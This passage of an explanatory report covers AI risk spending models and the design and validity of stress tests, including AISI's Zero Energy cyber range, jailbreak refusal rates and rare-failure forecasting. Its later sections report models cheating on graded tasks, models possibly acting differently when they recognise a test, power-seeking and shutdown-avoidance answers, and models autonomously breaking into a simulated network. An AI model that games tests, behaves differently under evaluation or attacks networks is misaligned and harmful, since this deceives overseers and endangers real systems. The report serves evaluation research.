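where u(c) is the well-being from consumption today, V is the well-being from the rest of life, and β discounts it because it comes later. One more dollar of spending costs u′(c), the well-being from a dollar of consumption, and gains −δ′(x) × βV by making survival more likely. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

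u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c) × c, and then multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by δ(x) gives

x ÷ c = [−δ′(x) × x ÷ δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV ÷ (u′(c) × c)]

In words, spending relative to consumption equals effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The value of remaining life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. The result is

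0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

A society that spends 1.8% as much on safety as on consumption spends about 1.8% of its GDP.

### The full model

The effectiveness of further spending depends on how much a society already spends, so the full model replaces the fixed 0.01 with a curve. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that amount, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

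| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of remaining life | 180 years of consumption | 90 to 270 | Data on small risks |
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% | Chosen, with expert surveys in mind |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% | Chosen |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% | Chosen |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | Chosen |
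| Risk aversion | 2 | Fixed | Convention |
| Yearly discount rate | About 1% | Fixed | Convention |
| Weight on future generations | None | None | Moral choice |

With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
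| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |

Better safety measures can lower the best level of spending, as with the 12.5% figure, because less money is then enough to remove most of the avoidable risk.

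A society should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about $4.20 worth, so optimal spending falls to zero if the risk, or the share of it that money can remove, is five times smaller. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input uniformly from its range. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

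The baseline numbers are inconsistent, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 times annual GDP, yet Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at only 0.6 times annual GDP. The equation includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. A simpler check shows the same problem. Annual GDP is about $86,000 per person, while lowering a person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life.

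Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's answers for risks of 0.5% and 1% then become the answers for risks of 5% and 10%. The best spending is zero at a risk of 1%, and at any risk below about 2.4%. It would also be zero in most of the simulations. The simpler calculation would give 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years instead of 1.8%. Large spending is still justified for someone who expects the danger within a decade and accepts the median estimates of 5% or 10% from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, or if money reduces the risk much more efficiently than the baseline assumes.

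### Lashkari's doubts

Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* praises Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data, but questions the effectiveness figure of 0.01. Nobody has measured how spending changes the probability of extinction.

Jones offered the US response to Covid-19 as a benchmark. The country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Lashkari replies that Covid caused identifiable deaths and the costs of fighting it were clear, whereas both the AI danger and the remedy are harder to define. Climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, may be a closer comparison. Neither comparison establishes the right amount to spend, and Jones himself doubts that the pandemic response was optimal.

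Lashkari also questions whether a society can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development. A rule that delays a new system might cost the government little but postpone medical advances for everyone. Jones's x would not include the harm from that delay.

### Accepting the technology in the first place

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether a society should use advanced AI at all if it speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest version of the model, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so the society should stop using AI at once.

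As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. With risk aversion of 1 (log utility), the society continues for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches about one in three. With risk aversion of 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

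A second version treats extinction as a one-time risk and lets AI lengthen lives as well. It compares 10% growth with AI to 2% growth without it.

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Largest acceptable risk if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

More consumption adds little to the well-being of people who are already rich, but a lower death rate offsets extinction risk directly. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may accept a new danger in exchange for a cure.

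Jones prefers to set risk aversion at 2 or more, partly because log utility would justify almost any risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Lashkari notes that studies of how the value of life rises with income imply risk aversion of only 0.3 to 0.8. If those studies are right, people would accept far more risk than in Jones's preferred cases. The spending model is less sensitive to this choice. Lowering risk aversion from 2 to 0.5 would raise the published spending figure from 15.8% to only about 19%.

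The two models are consistent because the first is about whether to accept the technology, while the second is about how much to spend on making it safer, taking the technology as given. A patient can reasonably accept an operation with a 1% chance of death and still pay for a better surgeon. The benefits that make the operation worthwhile also make survival more valuable. In the spending model, Jones raises the value of life to $15 million, partly to reflect the longer lives AI might bring, and the published answer rises from 15.8% to 20.2%.

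### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures instead of a model of the whole economy. Their package for the United States covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would take 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people in a world of nine billion, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the case for the package does not depend on benefits to distant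 generations or foreigners.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider 0.5 points more realistic. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion would lower the AI risk by only about 0.0045 points. Shulman and Thornley therefore assume that spending is more than twenty times as effective as Jones does, although their package covers three dangers, not just AI. Early spending may well be that effective if governments have neglected cheap precautions.

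The AI part of the package costs at most $10 billion. On the same valuation, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. Later measures would be harder to justify because less risk would remain. If the risk starts at 1% and two successive measures each halve it, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes 0.25.

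### If future people count

Jones's baseline gives no weight to people not yet born. Including one future generation as large as today's raises the published estimate of optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If all ten years of costs were counted, including that generation would raise the estimate from zero to a few percent.

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often count far more people than that. Shulman and Thornley object that if the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. The two would instead count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think could build extensive refuges for survivors.

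Giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's earlier model with unlimited consumption and risk aversion of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result depends on valuing a larger future population, which many people who want to protect future generations may not do.

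### Does averaging answer deep uncertainty?

A uniform distribution between 0% and 2% is a strong assumption, because it implies a 95% chance that the risk is above 0.1%. Someone unsure even of the order of magnitude might treat each tenfold range as equally likely. From 0.01% to 2%, that gives an average risk of about 0.38%, compared with 1% under the uniform distribution. When Jones raised the upper limit from 2% to 10%, average spending in the simulations rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP.

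Averaging the best spending levels for different risks is also different from choosing one level under uncertainty. With the full cost counted, a society should spend nothing if there is no risk and 23.2% of GDP if the risk is 20%. If the two cases are equally likely, the average of those levels is 11.6%. But a society that doesn't know which case it is in faces a 10% risk, so it should spend 15.8%.

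Lashkari suggests considering the maxmin rule, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. If only the risk is uncertain, a society following this rule would plan for the highest risk in the range. But Jones's ranges include the possibility that safety spending achieves nothing. In that worst case every dollar is wasted, so the society would spend nothing.

A break-even calculation doesn't require choosing a distribution. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. At $10 million per life and 330 million people, this breaks even if each year's spending lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 10,600. The spending in Jones's baseline would achieve only about a third of that reduction, while Shulman and Thornley's assumptions imply several times as much. Lashkari points out that societies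 learn about the danger while they develop the technology, so they could start with the cheapest measures and adjust the budget as evidence arrives. Researchers can test whether a safeguard stops a particular attack or failure, but they would still have to judge how much that lowers the chance of extinction.

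## How are adverse scenarios for testing AI systems designed?

Nobody can test every way a system might fail, so stress test designers choose a few scenarios and work out the details. Financial supervisors have more practice at this than AI developers, and two of their recent exercises show which details matter.

### A shock and the reactions to it

For its first system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) asked around 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, how they would respond to a sudden geopolitical crisis. Over the scenario's ten business days, yields on gilts (British government bonds) rise by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaults. The firms received a day-by-day story and price paths for about 40 market variables.

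The rise in gilt yields was slightly smaller than in the British gilt crisis of 2022, and the corporate bond shock was about as large as at the start of the Covid pandemic. Each part of the scenario had a precedent, and much of the severity came from combining the parts.

The Bank then had to account for the firms' reactions. Falling prices trigger margin calls, demands from trading partners for more cash or collateral. Pension schemes, insurers and investment funds faced about £94 billion of these calls and met most of them by pledging assets they already held. Some then sold bonds to rebuild their reserves. Each firm's plan might work if it were the only seller, but if ten funds each plan to sell £1 billion of bonds in a week when dealers will buy only £4 billion, most of the plans will fail.

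To find such conflicts, the Bank added up the firms' answers and compared what they expected of one another. Many funds were counting on short-term loans secured on bonds, which the banks did not intend to provide. In a second round, the Bank worsened the scenario to reflect the firms' first-round reactions and asked how their answers would change. The gilt market could largely absorb the selling, but buyers for corporate bonds suddenly became scarce, which no firm could have discovered by testing itself alone.

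The results also depended on the starting date. The exercise used the firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt market than they borrowed, but during 2024 they became large borrowers. The Bank therefore considers the exercise a better guide to how firms affect one another than to the size of their losses in a real crisis.

### A live test of insurers

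In May 2026, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), ran a test in which it revealed events as the test went on. Insurers usually receive the whole scenario in advance and calculate their losses. Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink ‘Dynamic’ Stress Test*, report that over three weeks the insurers faced an earthquake on the US West Coast, a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, a British windstorm, European floods and a cyber event. The Bank invited firms that together have more than 80% of the general insurance market that the PRA regulates.

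The insurers objected that so many disasters were very unlikely in such a short time. If each of the five had an independent 1-in-50 chance in a given year, all five would happen in the same year about once in 312 million years. But the PRA wanted to see how insurers respond to a series of shocks, and even an unlikely series can show when their staff run out of time. Some firms had to cancel leave and bring in technical experts at short notice, which supports the complaint about the burden but is also the kind of weakness that a calculation on paper would miss.

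KPMG (2026) raises a more serious objection: in a real crisis, insurers would also have had market data and messages from trade bodies, so the test may have made their decisions look worse than they would really be. Sue Dreksler, a KPMG partner, told Seers and Tinson that she did not expect the PRA to repeat the test in the same form, though others in the industry supported it. Two months later, in *Britain stress-tested insurers*, Dreksler (2026) argued that the country should have confidence in insurers.

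### AI as the cause of a shock

Supervisors are also considering AI as a source of financial shocks. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank planned to work through a scenario in which AI destroys jobs and businesses, and would consider adding the results to its bank stress tests. In April, according to Insurance Journal (2026), the Bank told lawmakers that it was simulating AI risks and would look for herding, in which AI trading agents all sell at once and deepen a price fall.

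Rees (2026) reports in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* that AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but the Bank has not decided. Its current exercise, on private markets, already includes some disruption from AI. In that scenario, AI companies lose value and the technology's development is held back.

All these exercises test whether institutions could withstand a shock involving AI. Testers can also put an AI system itself through an adverse scenario, but a good result on one kind of test does not imply a good result on the other. A bank might survive a crash in AI shares and still use an AI agent that leaks its customers' data. Herding needs both kinds of test, because an agent that sells sensibly on its own could do great damage if a thousand copies sold at the same time. Supervisors would need to run many agents together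 and then work out how their trades would affect the banks.

### From a threat model to a test

A test of an AI system starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm and how. Choosing threats for a test resembles choosing scenarios for a loss model, but testers also need to specify everything that could affect the result. For the multi-firm cyber event in the invented deployment, they might choose the following:

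| Element | Choice for the test |
|---|---|
| Harm | Many firms shut down at once |
| Actor | A criminal group of moderate skill |
| Access | A customer account that the group has taken over |
| Tools | The AI system and ordinary hacking software |
| Defences | Safeguards switched on and a security team on duty |
| Success measure | Control of a simulated firm's network |
| Stopping rule | 30 attempts, each lasting up to 24 hours |

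Changing a single row can change the conclusion. In the earlier ransomware example, 40% of the attacks got into a firm's network, but only 6% went on to encrypt its files. For the same attacks, testers who counted any intrusion as a success would report a success rate almost seven times as high as testers who counted only attacks that encrypted files.

The rule for when to stop testing matters most when no attack succeeds. If an AI system succeeds in 10% of its attempts, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 4%. Time limits have a similar effect, since a system that needs 30 hours will fail every 24-hour attempt. Testers should fix the number and length of attempts beforehand. Otherwise, a developer who wants the system to look safe could stop after a few failures, and a critic could continue until an attempt succeeded.

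### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and deployment

A capability test measures what an AI system can do when testers try to get the best performance from it. They often switch off its safeguards, because a refusal would hide its ability. A behaviour test measures what the system does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. For example, an agent asked to speed up a database might find that it could finish sooner by switching off the security logs, and the testers would record whether it did. OpenAI describes an evaluation of this general kind, which checks a model's alignment before the company's own staff may use it.

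Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections prevent prohibited uses. One common kind uses jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks concerning cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests, which can show whether old weaknesses have returned but doesn't reveal new ones.

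A refusal rate doesn't show how often a determined attacker would eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past them at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator may close the account after the first few. Testers need to examine the whole deployment to estimate how often attackers would succeed, including the monitoring software and the people who respond to its alerts.

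Multiplying the rates at each stage gives the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose that, with its safeguards off, the invented system completes an attack in 90% of attempts. The safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and the operator cuts off 80% of the rest before they do damage. An attempt then succeeds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.8% of the time, and 20 independent attempts have a 30% chance of at least one success. The 1.8% is too low if the attackers who can get past the safeguards are also the best at hiding from the operator. A test of the whole deployment would capture this correlation, which separate tests of the three stages would miss.

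### The Zero Energy cyber range

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published one of the most demanding capability tests so far. It used a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network that a model has to break into. The network represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The range has separate areas for offices, network management and research. It also has a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines.

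In earlier ranges, AISI deliberately left an attack path for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the new range as a test of whether models can discover and use an attack path that nobody planted. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details or internet access. AISI gave them one objective, to take administrative control of the research area, and no further help.

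| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The range took five months to build, but that doesn't indicate how long a human attacker would need to break in.

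Both successful models did original security research. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is a rapid advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

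GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 runs, which is good evidence that it can do so reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5%. But because every run used the same network, the results are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The range also had no security team watching for intruders. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice and respond. The test doesn't show whether the model could have avoided detection for that long, or how much slower it would have been if it had tried to stay hidden.

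A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold, although they still needed to obtain login details. The test therefore gives better evidence about attacks from inside a network than about breaking in from outside. For example, if a model had a one-in-four chance of gaining a foothold, it would succeed from outside only one time in four, even if it always succeeded once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

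Some of the other limits made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. Unlike most companies' networks, it had no real users or cloud systems.

AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better supporting software or help from a human expert could have improved the models' performance. GPT-5.6 Sol in particular might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI also didn't directly measure uplift, which is how much a model would help a human attacker. The study does change one input to a loss model, because at $168 a run, an attacker with $10,000 and unrestricted access could afford about 60 attempts.

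In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had reached a more reassuring conclusion about one of the same models. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI and Irregular used different targets, and AISI's setup error may explain part of the difference in results. Targets described as "hardened" can have quite different defences, so a decision-maker needs to know what was in the test as well as the score.

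A model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy was close to a direct test of this, and AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical.

### Working backwards from a disaster

AISI chose the conditions of its test and then observed the outcome. In a reverse stress test, testers start with an unacceptable outcome and search for conditions that would produce it. The Basel Committee recommended reverse stress tests to banks in its 2009 principles. A bank might start from insolvency and ask which combinations of losses and withdrawals could cause it, including ones its managers had never thought to test.

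For the invented deployment, the unacceptable outcome might be a $10 billion loss from the multi-firm cyber event. If each affected firm loses $2 million a day, it would take 5,000 firm-days of disruption to reach that loss. That could be 250 firms for 20 days, 1,000 firms for five days, or, if 4,000 firms use the system, all of them for 30 hours. An ordinary test with 100 firms and a one-day outage would produce a loss of only $200 million, which might be falsely reassuring.

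The developer can now test whether it could take longer than 30 hours to stop a failure affecting all its customers. If it could, the unacceptable outcome is possible. This conclusion doesn't require a probability, but it depends on the $2 million figure. If the cost per firm rose each day as stocks and cash ran out, the longer outages would reach the limit sooner.

A program can search for adverse scenarios automatically. It generates a scenario, runs it, scores how close it came to a disaster, and tries variations on the worst results. OpenAI uses automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a company's own system, to find weaknesses in its safeguards. An automated search can try far more variations than human testers could, but it will find only the kinds of harm its score measures. If the score is based on the length of outages, the search may never find an attack that steals data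 without interrupting service.

### The worst case and its frequency

A search for failures produces a misleadingly high failure rate because it concentrates on the conditions in which the system does badly. Suppose the operator of the invented system fails to cut off an attacker only when it is a weekend (two days in seven), the engineer on call cannot be reached (1 time in 50), and the security logs arrive late (1 time in 100). These conditions are unrelated, so all three occur together 1 time in 17,500.

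A thousand tests under ordinary conditions would have a 94% chance of missing the failure. A program that gave each of the three conditions a 50% chance of occurring would find it in about 125 of its 1,000 tests. This 12.5% failure rate is higher than the operator's rate in practice because the program chose the conditions more often than they would normally arise. To recover the true rate, analysts have to scale down each failure by how many times more often the program chose those conditions. Here the program chose them about 2,190 times as often as they would normally arise, and dividing 12.5% by 2,190 gives 1 in 17,500 again.

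This correction works for accidents if analysts know how often each condition occurs. It can badly mislead them about attackers, who also choose their conditions. A group that always attacks at weekends faces odds of 1 in 5,000, and one that also knows when the engineer cannot be reached faces odds of 1 in 100. The worst case a search finds may therefore be closer than the average case to what happens in a deliberate attack. How close depends on how much the attackers know, which the search does not reveal.

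### Two ways to organise an assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, organises its guidance around the stages of an assessment. In its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the report on cyber risk covers assessing a model's capabilities separately from assessing mitigations, the measures that reduce misuse. This makes it easier to see how much a developer relies on its safeguards. If a model has a dangerous ability and good safeguards, its risk could rise sharply when somebody gets past them or steals the model, which would not happen with a model that lacked the ability.

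The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025, divides a risk scenario into three parts. An assessor identifies the deployment environment (where the system will operate), the threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (which of the system's abilities would make the harm possible).

In the Forum's terms, Zero Energy is a capability assessment, and the safeguards still need to be assessed. In the laboratory's terms, the environment is a small company network with no security team, the threat is an AI system instructed to attack, and the enabling capability is hacking without human help. The laboratory's description shows more clearly what would need to change for a different customer. If a hospital gave the same model access to patients' records, the environment would be riskier even though the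 model's abilities and safeguards had not changed.

A developer could combine the approaches by using the laboratory's three parts to write a scenario, then following the Forum's separation by running it with the safeguards off and again with them on. The difference between the two results would measure what the safeguards contribute in that environment.

### Severity, coverage and who chooses

A test is most informative when some systems pass and others fail. AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for much longer, but two models solved it on every attempt, so the range can now distinguish models of that strength only by their speed and cost. A range that no model could solve would be equally uninformative. A series of ranges with increasingly strong defences would show where each model begins to fail, although AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than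 earlier ranges.

Plausibility is harder to judge for AI than for finance because there have been few AI crises. Testers can still check each condition in a scenario separately, much as the Bank of England combined shocks that had each happened before. An attack that requires a stolen account, an unpatched server and an absent security team may never have happened with a particular AI system, but each condition is common enough to be believable. The absence of defenders in Zero Energy would be realistic for a small manufacturer on a Sunday night but not for a large bank.

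The main limit on coverage is the work of building the scenarios. Three options each for the harm, actor, access, tools and defences would give 243 combinations. Running each one 12 times at $168 a run would cost only about $490,000, but AISI took five months to build one environment. Testers could instead choose 18 combinations that include every pair of options, which would take far less work. They might still miss a failure that requires three particular options together, as in the example of the weekend, the engineer and the logs.

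The scenarios also depend on who chooses them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose "severe" scenarios that barely hurt them, and AI developers have a similar reason to choose tests that their systems will pass. A regulator has less reason to be lenient but knows less about the system. If it publishes its scenarios in advance, developers can prepare for those and neglect others. This is an argument for revealing the scenarios only during the test, as the PRA did.

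The Bank of England's first system-wide exercise offers a reasonable compromise. The Bank made the final choice of scenario but drew on the firms' own stress tests, past crises and its own models. Similarly, AI developers could be required to disclose the failures that worry them most, while an independent body chose the scenarios and kept some secret. The body would also need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release with its safeguards off, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

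## How can one tell whether a stress test is valid?

An independent body can choose good scenarios and still run a test that misleads people. The test might not measure what it is supposed to, or it might give a different result when repeated. It might also omit important conditions, or its scores might not predict what happens after deployment.

A test can do well on some of these points and badly on others. The Zero Energy result repeated almost perfectly, but it came from a single network, and the setup error made the test a better measure of attacks from inside a network than from outside.

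### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers run a system n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be much lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to show that. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take 3 million clean runs, which would cost about $500 million at the $168 that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost on Zero Energy.

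One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. If the developer then fixed the fault, testers would have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

Similar inputs weaken the evidence. The 3,000 runs might consist of 100 questions, each reworded 30 times. If all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, the testers have only 100 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

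Uneven coverage has a similar effect. If only 30 of the 3,000 runs are in languages other than English, the limit for those languages is about 10%. An area may have few known failures just because few people have looked there. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that areas with few entries in their list of unsolved problems may be poorly explored rather than well understood.

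The 3/n limit does not apply to attackers who adapt. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 gets past a system's safeguards. A test with 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of finding none of these, but an attacker who finds one can reuse and share it. The safeguards could then fail close to 100% of the time against people who have that prompt.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can estimate the rate of rarer failures by making them happen more often and then correcting for the increase. This is importance sampling, the method behind the previous section's correction for the weekend, the engineer and the late logs. Testers can also use it on a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries. Testers could alter a copy so that it gives harmful answers half the time, then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided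 by the altered copy's. If the average weight is 1 in 500,000, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in a million. The testers might need only thousands of samples instead of millions. But if the altered copy never gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original could give, the estimate will be too low.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, forecasts rare failures by extrapolating from the requests most likely to cause them. A model's answer to the same request can vary, so a request it refuses once may work on the hundredth try. The team calls the chance that a request produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word or part of a word. These estimates let testers compare requests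 even if none has yet caused a failure. An earlier study by Wu and Hilton forecast how often a model would produce one particular word or part of a word.

As the number of requests grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. The logarithm of that probability shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In an invented case where each tenfold increase shrinks it by a third, the results would be:

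| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The team converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

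To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety test. They made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

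Some forecasts were still far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. In absolute terms, the average errors were less than two percentage points, so the largest misses mostly involved very small probabilities. Such small probabilities can still matter for a system that answers billions of requests.

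The team also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 requests had a 1-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 86%.

Much of this work measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, but a model could give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for keywords. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

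In another experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role, such as acting as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned answer was five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when none of the instructions in the test had made a misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when testers would most need a forecast. A model's answers to artificial questions may also differ from how it would act.

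Forecasts like these help when a deployment is much larger than the test, but they depend on both involving the same kinds of request. The attackers in these experiments did not adapt to the model's answers. Developers could reduce any mismatch by measuring elicitation probabilities on real requests after release and updating the forecast as usage changes.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 300 of the 3,000 clean runs would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognised every test, no number of clean runs would give a useful limit.

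A model that detects it is being tested will usually look safer than it is, because it may behave well in a behaviour test or hide a dangerous ability in a capability test. But it could also look more dangerous than it is if it treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and does things it would not do to real customers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for deliberate underperformance when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. Unlike underperformance, cheating inflates a model's score if graders count it as success. For instance, a model that finds the answer file may get full marks for a task it cannot do.

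OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. These checks are useful but depend on the developer answering accurately and on the model's written reasoning revealing what it is trying to do. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

### Weak attempts to draw out abilities

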